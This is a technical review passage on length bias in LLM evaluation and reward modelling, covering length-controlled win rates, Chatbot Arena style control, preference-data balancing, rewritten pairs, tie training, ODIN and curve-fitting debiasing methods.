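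To check both approaches, they recruited 25 technology workers who know language models. The raters judged answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B wrote under different prompts. The "quality" prompt in the table asked for detail but also for relevance and logic.

| Win rate (%) | Humans, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
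|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen1.5, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3, quality | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5, quality | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

Hu and colleagues cite the gap between the first and third columns, for example 10.8% against 35.2%, as evidence that the LC win rate is misaligned with human preferences. This comparison is unfair because the raters saw the answers at their actual lengths, while the LC win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal lengths, so the correction is supposed to produce a difference between the two.

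The fourth column is a better test because it shows how people judged answers of similar length. For a third prompt, which simply asked for detail, the LC win rates came within 3.4 points of these human results for all three models. For concise answers, the LC win rates were too high by 5.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 18 for Llama 3 and 22 for Qwen1.5. People rejected the concise answers of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 about as often when the opposing answer was also short, so brevity did not cause those losses.

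The regression's known weaknesses could explain this, since concise answers are rarely as long as the baseline's and may also have dropped content. The errors on the quality prompt are in the opposite direction. Human judges preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to references of similar length 59% of the time, but the LC win rate was 49%, which would suggest that the prompt only made the answers longer. In all these comparisons, the LC win rate and the win rate against matched references need not agree exactly even if both are right, because the first is estimated at the baseline's length, about 364 words on average, and the second at the length of the tested answer.

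The LC win rate also behaved oddly for very long answers. When Hu and colleagues scored the five sets of reference answers against the usual baseline, the LC win rate rose from 44% at an average of 146 words to 54% at 708 words, then dropped to 36% at 913 words. Over that last step, the raw win rate fell only from 71% to 67%. The longest answers may have been somewhat worse, but an 18-point drop suggests that the regression attributed too much of their success to length.

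With matched references, the automatic judge stayed within 1.2 points of the human raters for every model and prompt, compared with gaps of 2.3 to 5.4 points for raw win rates on the usual benchmark. The method can also show how much of a training gain remains after controlling for length. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by an average of 80 to 85 words and raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or about 68% to 84% of the raw gains.

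Matching references to the length of a model's answers has its own drawbacks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the references to set lengths, and an 800-word reply to a simple question may be worse than the one it would have written without a length requirement. A wordy model is then compared with a weaker reference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality. The scores of two models are also harder to compare, because a terse model and a wordy one are judged against different references. And because each length range spans 200 words, a 20-word answer can still be compared with a 180-word one.

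### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People also vote for length and formatting, so the organization behind Chatbot Arena applied a regression to its own human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four measurements of style to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the ratings: the number of tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. (Markdown is the simple markup that chat interfaces turn into formatted text.) The probability that model A beats model B becomes

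P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ_k γ_k · z_k )

where β is a model's strength, z_k is the normalized value of (feature_A − feature_B)/(feature_A + feature_B) for the k-th feature, and γ_k is that feature's coefficient. The strengths β then give the style-controlled ranking.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
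| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length's coefficient is about eight times that of lists and 13 times that of bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has about a 56% chance of beating an equally strong model's answer, up from 50%. The same advantage in lists raises the chance to 51%. In the bottom row, which leaves out length, the coefficient of lists more than triples, because answers with many lists tend to be long and the regression attributes some of length's effect to lists.

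The ranking changed considerably even though the coefficients were small. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have moved Claude 3 Opus up only to 14th, and controlling for formatting alone would have moved it to 8th. Many models had nearly equal ratings, so a small adjustment could move one past several others.

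Arena fits one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each. Arena's coefficient depends on everyone's votes, so a developer who truncates bad answers can hardly change it. But the regression assumes that length sways voters equally whichever models they are comparing. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational, which makes the effect of length hard to separate from that of quality. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem, for instance, makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the two effects.

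Because these votes come from people, the correction also depends on the assumption that people's preference for longer answers is a bias. That assumption is already in doubt for AlpacaEval's crowd workers.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Arena, by then renamed LMArena, extended its regression. In the post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, rated in five steps from very negative to very positive. They planned to apply these controls to every category of the leaderboard and repeated the warning about unobserved confounders.

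Style control appears to have become the normal setting for chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that its search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. This exception implies that other leaderboards used the correction. In 2026, a user complained in andreferretti's thread *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the style-controlled data, and an Arena employee updated the data by hand. In May 2026, Arena added two features unrelated to style, after noticing that some votes favored the model on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation.

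People still prefer longer answers when comparing models newer than those of 2024. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations with current models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with some comparisons ending in ties. Controlling for length moved the wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

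Scale AI also controls for formatting and loading time, and found that users favored answers that took longer to load. It guesses that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Slower models could equally be giving better answers, in which case the control penalizes them for quality. Claude's "thinking" variants, which reason at length before replying, dropped in the ranking under this control.

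Developers have mostly used LC win rates to measure whether training worked. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, for example, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the length bias of reward models, train on the corrected scores and report the LC win rates of the resulting models. The human ratings of concise answers are a reason to be cautious about this use. If LC win rates overrate models that write briefly, they will also overrate training methods that mainly shorten answers. Raw win rates err in the opposite direction, so an improvement in both is more convincing than an improvement in either alone.

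The correlation of 0.98 with human votes was measured on 38 models from early 2024 and may not hold for later ones. The early models' LC win rates ranged from 2% to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, and ranking such different models is easier than ranking close competitors. As new models beat GPT-4 Turbo on nearly every instruction, their win rates also cluster just below 100%, where a few verdicts can change the order.

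The human side of the comparison has changed too. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the Llama 4 version Meta had entered as a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Once developers tune models to please Arena's voters, agreement with those votes becomes weaker evidence of quality. Agreement with votes is also a limited goal. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that the preferences of automatic judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Anyone running a new test of the LC win rate would have to choose between Arena's raw and style-controlled rankings, which differ, and a length-controlled score could agree well with one and poorly with the other.

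## Balancing and matching preference data by length

Length-controlled win rates correct verdicts that a judge has already given. Developers who train their own reward model can address length bias before training by changing the preference pairs the model learns from. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, so the method fits into any existing training setup. But the loss doesn't discourage the model from using length, so the model will learn any length pattern that remains in the data.

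### Balancing, truncation and mismatched answers

Singhal and colleagues tried three such changes in 2023. Length balancing groups the pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, balancing removes pairs from the larger group until both groups are the same size. Across the dataset, a length difference of any size then no longer predicts which answer was chosen.

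Confidence-based truncation follows from their finding that the few pairs with large margins mostly fit the length pattern. They trained one reward model to measure each pair's average margin, then trained a second on the roughly 50% of pairs the first was least confident about.

Mismatched-answer augmentation adds 25% more pairs. In each new pair, the rejected answer to a prompt is labeled as better than an answer to a different prompt. To rank these pairs correctly, the reward model has to account for whether an answer fits the prompt.

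| | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: correlation | Stack: accuracy | Stack: correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and the within-prompt correlation of reward with length. Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Some loss is expected if the held-out pairs still favored longer answers, because a model that ignores length can't use it to predict which answer was preferred. But on WebGPT, where the original model had learned little besides length, the balanced model was less accurate than always picking the longer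 answer, which would score 55.7%.

Only the mismatched answers lowered the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, although they don't target length. They gave the reward model another easy pattern to learn. They may also mildly discourage length, since the winners in the added pairs are answers that had lost before, which tend to be shorter.

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies on the altered rewards and compared them with the policy from standard PPO.

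| | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate | Stack: tokens | Stack: win rate | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Balancing | – | – | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |
| Truncation | 141 | 44% | 244 | 44% | 97 | 50% |
| Mismatched answers | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58% | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than before training and still beat those of standard PPO. On RLCD, the answers became longer and lost more often than they won. The paper reports no policy for balanced WebGPT data, where the reward model was close to chance. Training with mismatched answers reduced the correlation with length on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy still wrote longer answers than standard PPO, so a weaker correlation does not guarantee shorter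 answers.

### Why balanced data can still teach length

A dataset can be balanced by length overall but not within each type of prompt. Suppose that half the prompts ask for explanations, and the longer answer wins 80% of those comparisons, while the other half ask for a single fact, and the shorter answer wins 80%. Over the whole dataset, the longer answer wins half the time, so length alone doesn't predict the winner. But a reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt can pick the winner 80% of the time using only prompt type and length.

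Balancing each part of the data separately helps if the developer has chosen the parts well. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits each of its sub-datasets by whether the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one and draws a balanced sample from the two groups. This is coarser than Singhal's bins, because the longer chosen answers could still exceed the rejected ones by 200 tokens on average while the shorter ones fall short by only 20. The paper also adds an explicit length penalty to the reward model's loss.

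Length can also return through features that accompany it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze this for log-linear policies, a simple class of model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Take the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and split the result into Δ_c, for features that the preference really depends on, and Δ_s, for spurious ones such as length. Training can produce reliance on the spurious features in two ways:

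- E[Δ_s] ≠ 0: the chosen answer is, on average, longer or shorter.
- E[Δ_s · Δ_c] ≠ 0: differences in length go together with differences in content.

Collecting more preference data from the same source removes neither the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses nor the link between length and content. Balancing the data by length sets the average difference to zero but leaves that link in place.

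This may explain the RLCD result. The dataset's builders generated the preferred and rejected answers by giving a model different prompts, for instance by asking it for unhelpful outputs. The balanced reward model still ranked 73% of pairs correctly, so it had plenty to learn from besides length, and the features that make an answer helpful may also make it longer. In that case, part of the remaining correlation of 0.62 reflects differences in helpfulness. The experiment can't show how much, because it never varied length while keeping the content fixed.

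### What balancing throws away

Pairs in which the longer answer won outnumber pairs in which the shorter one won, and balancing must remove at least as many pairs as this surplus. Based on the shares of longer winners, the surplus is about 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD. It includes pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better.

In an invented example, annotators don't care about length and choose the answer with more correct facts 80% of the time. The longer answer has more facts in 75 of 100 pairs, so it wins 65 of the 100 (60 of those 75 and 5 of the other 25). Balancing then drops 30 of those 65 pairs at random, so that longer and shorter answers win 35 each.

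| | Pairs before | Answer with more facts wins | Pairs after | Answer with more facts wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer has more facts | 75 | 80% | 47 | 68% |
| Shorter answer has more facts | 25 | 80% | 23 | 88% |

After balancing, a reward model that counts facts can lower its loss by also subtracting points for length, whereas before, using length would not have helped. In the Bradley–Terry fit, having more facts still adds 1.39 points, but being longer now subtracts 0.62. Balancing has created a bias against long answers in data that had no length bias. A similar effect could explain why the correlations on WebGPT and Stack ended slightly below zero.

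Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report a real case of such damage in *Patterning in Practice*. They keep all the pairs but weight them differently in training, aiming to make the reward model worse when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and better when it has the plainer one. To set the weights, they estimate how upweighting each pair would change the model's loss on RM-Bench, a benchmark that has three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting.

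For a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 42% to 57% when the correct answer was plainer and fell from 88% to 74% when it was more elaborate. When both answers had the same style, accuracy barely changed, from 71% to 69%. The model had lost some of its preference for elaborate style without getting better at recognizing correct answers. Even the gain on plainer correct answers may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result.

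The side effect appeared on harmless requests that an assistant should not refuse. When the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy dropped from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. A reward model learns from such pairs to prefer helping over refusing, but the method had cut their average weight to 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, because the helpful answers were longer. Restoring these weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on plainer answers.

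They also tried weights based on length alone. This reversed the bias, making the reward model more accurate when the correct answer was plainer than when it was more elaborate. The model also lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

Developers with enough data can discard more of it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 project that selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million and used them to train reward models with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Building a dataset this way costs far more than reweighting a public one.

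### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

Kim and colleagues add pairs instead of removing them, and construct each new pair so that length or content stays the same. They start from 699,000 preference pairs and keep those in which the preferred answer is longer and falls into a different length bin. There are five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. After excluding the most extreme differences, they sample 50,000 pairs and have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the answers in two ways:

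- Content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning but move the answer to the other answer's length bin, by adding or removing filler and repetition, paraphrasing, or changing the format.
- Length-fixed rewrites stay in the same bin but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting facts. In one example, a singer's fourth studio album becomes his fifth.

This produced about 945,000 new comparisons. Kim and colleagues set aside the original preference labels and scored everything with a reference reward model. When the longer answer, A, scored higher than the shorter one, B, they compared B with a rewrite of A at B's length, and A with rewrites of B at A's length. If more than half of these comparisons reversed the model's original ranking, they concluded that A had won because of its length. This happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%.

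For each of these pairs, the new training set includes the comparison of A′ with B, in which B is now the winner. It also includes comparisons of an original answer with its length-fixed rewrite A″, in which the original is the winner. The set has 412,286 pairs, about half of each kind.

Both labels are questionable. One reverses the dataset's original preference for the longer answer, based only on the reference model's comparison of B with a rewrite of A. If A was better because it contained more, and the rewrite A′ dropped some of that content to fit B's length, B may win because A′ is now the worse answer. The procedure would count this as length bias. The other label assumes that every length-fixed rewrite is worse than the original. But one of the rewriting techniques is elaboration, and the elaborated answer about the singer names hit songs from two albums. It isn't clear why a reward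 model should learn to prefer the vaguer original.

It is therefore crucial that the language model can change length while holding content fixed. Padding an answer without adding information is fairly easy, but cutting one from 300 tokens to 90 without losing any is possible only if the original was mostly padding. Kim and colleagues checked length by bin, which still allows one answer to be twice as long as another in the same bin. To check content, they trained a classifier to distinguish content-fixed rewrites from length-fixed ones. They took its training labels from the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini, so every content-fixed rewrite counted as having the same meaning and every length-fixed one as having a different meaning. If GPT-4o-mini habitually drops details when it shortens an answer, the classifier learns to label those shortened answers as having the same meaning. It rejected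 less than 0.5% of the content-fixed rewrites and about 1% of the length-fixed ones. They report no human ratings of the rewrites, so the evidence that content stayed fixed is weak.

### What the matched pairs changed

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the winning answer was at least two length bins shorter. Random guessing would score 50% on every row of this table.

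| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench: safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena pairs with a much shorter winner | 24.9% | 49.3% |

They conclude that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The strong preference for long answers did disappear on the Arena pairs, but all five scores ended within three points of chance, including the chat score, which had been well above it. The average on RewardBench rose only because the original model had done worse than chance on safety and reasoning. On RewardBench 2, which offers four answers per question, they report that the average rose from 25.0% to 27.6%. But the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, which would make the result a small decline.

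Reward models trained on matched pairs seem to produce better policies. Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval's instructions. The policy trained with the original reward model had a raw win rate of 28.5% and an LC win rate of 19.0%. Two policies trained with matched-pair reward models had raw win rates of 30.7% and 32.6%, and LC win rates of 36.1% and 37.2%. Against Llama 3 8B, the raw win rates were 3.4% for the original policy and 4.4% and 4.5% for the new ones. Since LC win rates can greatly overrate concise answers, the smaller gains in raw win rate are the safer measure of improvement.

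The new policies' answers were about half as long as those of the policy before PPO, whereas PPO with the original reward model had barely changed the length. There is no obvious reason why a reward that didn't depend on length would shorten answers that much, so training on the matched pairs may have led the reward model to penalize length or something correlated with it.

### Ties instead of winners

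The rewriting model may also leave traces in the data. In every length-fixed pair, the loser is GPT-4o-mini's rewrite and the winner is an original answer, so a reward model could rank these pairs correctly by learning to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar problem in preference data where one fixed model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers. Reward accuracy during training differed by about 27% between this data and data from a larger pool of models with a judge. The paper attributes this difference to systematic signals beyond the intended preference.

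Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose a remedy that would also prevent this. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and let each answer win half the time. If the reward model gives one answer m points more than the other, its average loss on the tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the score gap m between the longer and shorter versions is zero. It rises to 0.81 if the model gives the longer version one extra point, so training pushes the two scores together. The model can't lower its loss by favoring the rewriter's style either, because that style appears equally often on the winning and losing sides.

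A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the ties on which an already trained model's scores differ most. In experiments that included large language models, these ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

Ties still require someone to judge that two answers are equally good. In a discussion of the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a commenter imagined developers who can't measure quality directly and have only careful but imperfect judgments of it. The reply conceded that ties can't make a model more accurate than those judgments, though they can reduce its reliance on cruder signals. If the judge overlooks a detail missing from the shorter version of an answer, training on the tie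 teaches the reward model to give that detail no value.

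## Reward models with a separate length component

A reward model trained on balanced data can still depend on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length for an ordinary reward model trained on Skywork-Preference-80K, a public dataset that the paper describes as having no explicit preference for length. Several methods therefore change the reward model itself. They split its score into two parts, train one to capture the effect of length, and discard that part before training the policy.

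To see why this can work, let the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one be q + l, where q comes from the part of the model that developers keep and l from the part they discard. The loss for the pair is −log σ(q + l), and its gradient pushes q upward with a strength of 1 − σ(q + l), the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer. Suppose the longer answer wins 66 of 100 pairs and q starts at zero. Without a length part, every pair pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the 66 pairs outweigh the other 34 and the model learns to favor longer answers. If the length part already gives longer answers a lead of 0.66 points, which corresponds to a 66% chance of winning, each of the 66 pairs pushes with a strength of 0.34 and each of the 34 with a strength of 0.66. Both groups add up to 22.4 and cancel out, so training doesn't push the part that developers keep to favor longer answers.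 Balancing the data aims for the same result but requires discarding pairs.

This only helps if the discarded part learns length and little else.

### A small model for the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used two separate reward models. The main expert is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias expert has 560 million. They combine the two as a product of experts, an older technique that multiplies the probabilities of several models. If the main expert gives the chosen answer a probability p and the bias expert gives it p′, the combined probability is

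p · p′ / (p · p′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′))

If two experts each give a response a 73% chance of being preferred, their combined prediction is 88%. In the Bradley–Terry model, each 73% corresponds to a lead of one point, and the two leads add up to two points.

Shen and colleagues assume that length is the simplest pattern available, so they restrict the bias expert to learning simple patterns, without referring to length anywhere in the training. The bias expert is small and has a higher learning rate, which tends to favor coarse patterns. They also add random noise to its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words), which blurs the meaning of an answer but not its length. Both experts train together on the same pairs, and PPO then uses only the main expert.

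Ordinary PPO raised the average answer length from the starting model's 513 characters to 689, while PPO with the main expert raised it to 586. Human annotators gave the policy trained with the main expert a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO and 54% against the starting model, with ties counting as half a win. Shen and colleagues note that the annotators saw only a limited number of samples.

The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one built on Alpaca. The bias expert had probably learned more than length, because in tests with BLOOMZ it ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, almost as many as the main expert.

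Another experiment suggests that the separation was incomplete. Shen and colleagues trained one policy on the bias expert alone and scored its answers with several reward models. On one of two prompt sets, the main experts built on LLaMA and BLOOMZ gave this policy average scores of 3.85 and 1.23, compared with 3.43 and 0.97 for the policy trained with the full method. A reward model built on GPT-J, a different language model, ranked the bias-trained policy last, below even the model before PPO. The main experts thus still rewarded much of what the policy had learned from the bias expert. On the other prompt set, one main expert again ranked the bias-trained policy first, but the other ranked it below the policy trained with the full method.

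### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tell the discarded part explicitly to track length. They use a single language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features, h(x, y). An ordinary reward model multiplies this vector by one set of weights to get the score. ODIN has two sets, called heads, one for quality and one for length:

r_Q(x, y) = W_Q · h(x, y)

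r_L(x, y) = W_L · h(x, y)

The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to the sum of the two scores:

L_rank = −log σ( [r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺)] − [r_Q(x, y⁻) + r_L(x, y⁻)] )

By itself, this loss can't separate anything. If one head gives an answer two points more and the other gives it two points less, the sum stays the same, so the loss doesn't determine which head should hold the effect of length. A second loss assigns it:

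L_length = |ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over the answers in a training batch. The first term is smallest when the quality score has no linear relation to length. Because it uses an absolute value, it penalizes a preference for short answers as much as one for long answers. The second term decreases as the length head's score becomes more positively correlated with length. L_length reaches its minimum of −1 when the correlation with length is zero for the quality head and one for the length head. A correlation needs many answers to be reliable, so the software gathers rewards and lengths from all processors before computing it.

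A third loss keeps the heads from relying on the same features:

L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|

It is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. The full loss is

L = L_rank + λ_L · [L_length(y⁺) + L_length(y⁻)] + λ_O · L_orth

with both λ set to 1. The correlations are computed separately for the chosen and the rejected answers.

Setting W_Q to zero would satisfy the terms that constrain the quality head, because every answer would get the same quality score, unrelated to length, and W_Q · W_L would be zero. The length head could then do all the ranking, and developers would have no useful quality score left after discarding it. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalization, which separates a weight vector's direction from its size. With the size fixed, training can change W_Q's direction but can't shrink it to zero, and the orthogonality loss depends only on the angle between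 the heads.

The reward model's training data was 22,065 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Both the reward model and the policy started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. On held-out data, the Pearson correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the rewards with the order of the lengths, fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01. Accuracy dropped from 70.1% to 69.2%.

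### What zero correlation leaves in place

These are the figures usually cited for ODIN. Chen and colleagues also split the accuracy by whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and those results are less clear-cut.

| | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

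Even after ODIN removes the correlation with length, its quality head is wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter answer. It picks the longer answer in 82.4% of the test pairs where people preferred the longer one, and in 54.6% of those where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so ODIN picks the longer answer about 73% of the time overall, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. ODIN therefore moved less than halfway towards the annotators' rate of 66%. A model that ignored everything connected with length would pick the longer answer 50% of the time.

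How can a score that doesn't correlate with length favor the longer answer in 73% of pairs? One possible reason is that ODIN measures a pooled correlation, over answers to many different prompts. The ranking loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. Training can therefore reduce the pooled correlation by lowering the scores of prompts that call for long answers, without changing which answer wins. Here is an invented example:

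| Prompt | Length in tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fact | 50 | 2.00 |
| Asks for a fact | 100 | 3.00 |
| Asks for an explanation | 250 | 1.75 |
| Asks for an explanation | 300 | 2.75 |

The correlation over these four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Best-of-N would choose it both times. Reinforcement learning would also favor it, at least with ReMax, one of the two algorithms that Chen and colleagues used. ReMax subtracts the score of another answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant. They did not report within-prompt correlations, so it isn't clear how much ODIN had this problem.

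However, the split accuracies don't prove that the quality head is biased. Suppose a reward model counts correct facts and ignores length, the longer answer has more facts in 85 of 100 pairs, and annotators choose the answer with more facts 70% of the time. The longer answer then wins 64 pairs. The reward model's accuracy is 70% overall, but 93% when the longer answer won and only 29% when the shorter one did. This gap is wider than that of either model in the ODIN comparison, and it comes entirely from the content of the answers and the annotators' mistakes. Equal accuracy on both kinds of pairs is therefore a suitable target only if longer and shorter answers are equally good on average.

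### Policies trained with ODIN

The human study is more informative than the accuracies, because a quality head that still favored padding should have produced policies that wrote padded answers. Chen and colleagues compared policies trained with ODIN with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They formed three groups in which the two policies' answers had about the same average length, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. These lengths match the answers of the starting model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model trained with DPO, respectively.

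Eight college students each judged 90 pairs of answers, drawn from 60 prompts per group, and every pair received at least three ratings. They could choose either answer or rate the two as similar. In all three groups they preferred ODIN's answers, and the gap between wins and losses grew with length. Because the policies' average lengths matched, a general preference for long answers can't explain the result, though the two answers to any particular prompt could still differ in length. The students were also told to value brevity and penalize needless detail, which not every user would do.

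ODIN's policies also did better than length-penalized ones at equal response length when GPT-4 was the judge. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this evidence is limited because GPT-4 mostly compared each policy with the starting model, and the only head-to-head comparison was with length-penalized policies. ODIN was therefore never directly compared with a policy trained on the unmodified reward.

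Bu and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, using their own implementation of ODIN and the WebGPT data. ODIN's policy won 28% of the time and lost 31%, which suggests no benefit. But Lamparth and colleagues note that this test compared the policies after a fixed number of training steps, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261. Matching the ordinary policy with answers a fifth shorter could count as a success, especially if the judge favors longer answers. The two studies also used different preference data, so they don't directly contradict each other.

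ODIN made little difference on tests of knowledge and reasoning. At equal lengths, its policies scored 0.7 to 1 point higher than ordinary ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and within a point of them on the other three benchmarks, sometimes slightly lower.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

ODIN's length loss detects only a linear relation between reward and length. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens get rewards of 1, 3 and 1, the Pearson correlation is zero, although reward depends on length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) replace the length head with a small separate network, f, which predicts the reward from length alone and can learn a nonlinear relation.

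Training has three stages. In the first, they train an ordinary reward model and deliberately leave its length bias in place. In the second, they freeze the reward model and train f to follow its scores, using the loss

L_fit = −|ρ(r, f(len))|

In the third, they train the reward model on the preference pairs again, with an added penalty for agreeing with the curve:

L_debiased = L_BT + |ρ(r, f(len))|

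L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In this stage, training alternates every eight steps between the reward model and f. It moves the reward model away from the curve, fits f to whatever dependence on length remains, then repeats. Each loss treats the other network's output as fixed, so the reward model can't lower its loss by making f worse.

The formula still uses a Pearson correlation, but it correlates the reward with the curve instead of with length itself. In the example above, f can learn the values 1, 3 and 1, which correlate perfectly with the rewards and show that the reward depends on length. In general, the function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length. If f learned this function exactly and the penalty reached zero, answers of every length would have the same average reward. This average is still taken over all prompts, so the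 model can still reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of prompts with long answers.

The network has only about 6,400 parameters. It first converts the length into 32 numbers using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, so it can represent both sharp and gradual changes. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in places dips slightly. A linear correction fitted to all lengths would subtract too little from answers in the steep part and too much from those in the flat part.

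Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN on Anthropic's human preference data, where the preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies and that 58%.

| | All pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Longer answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
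| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
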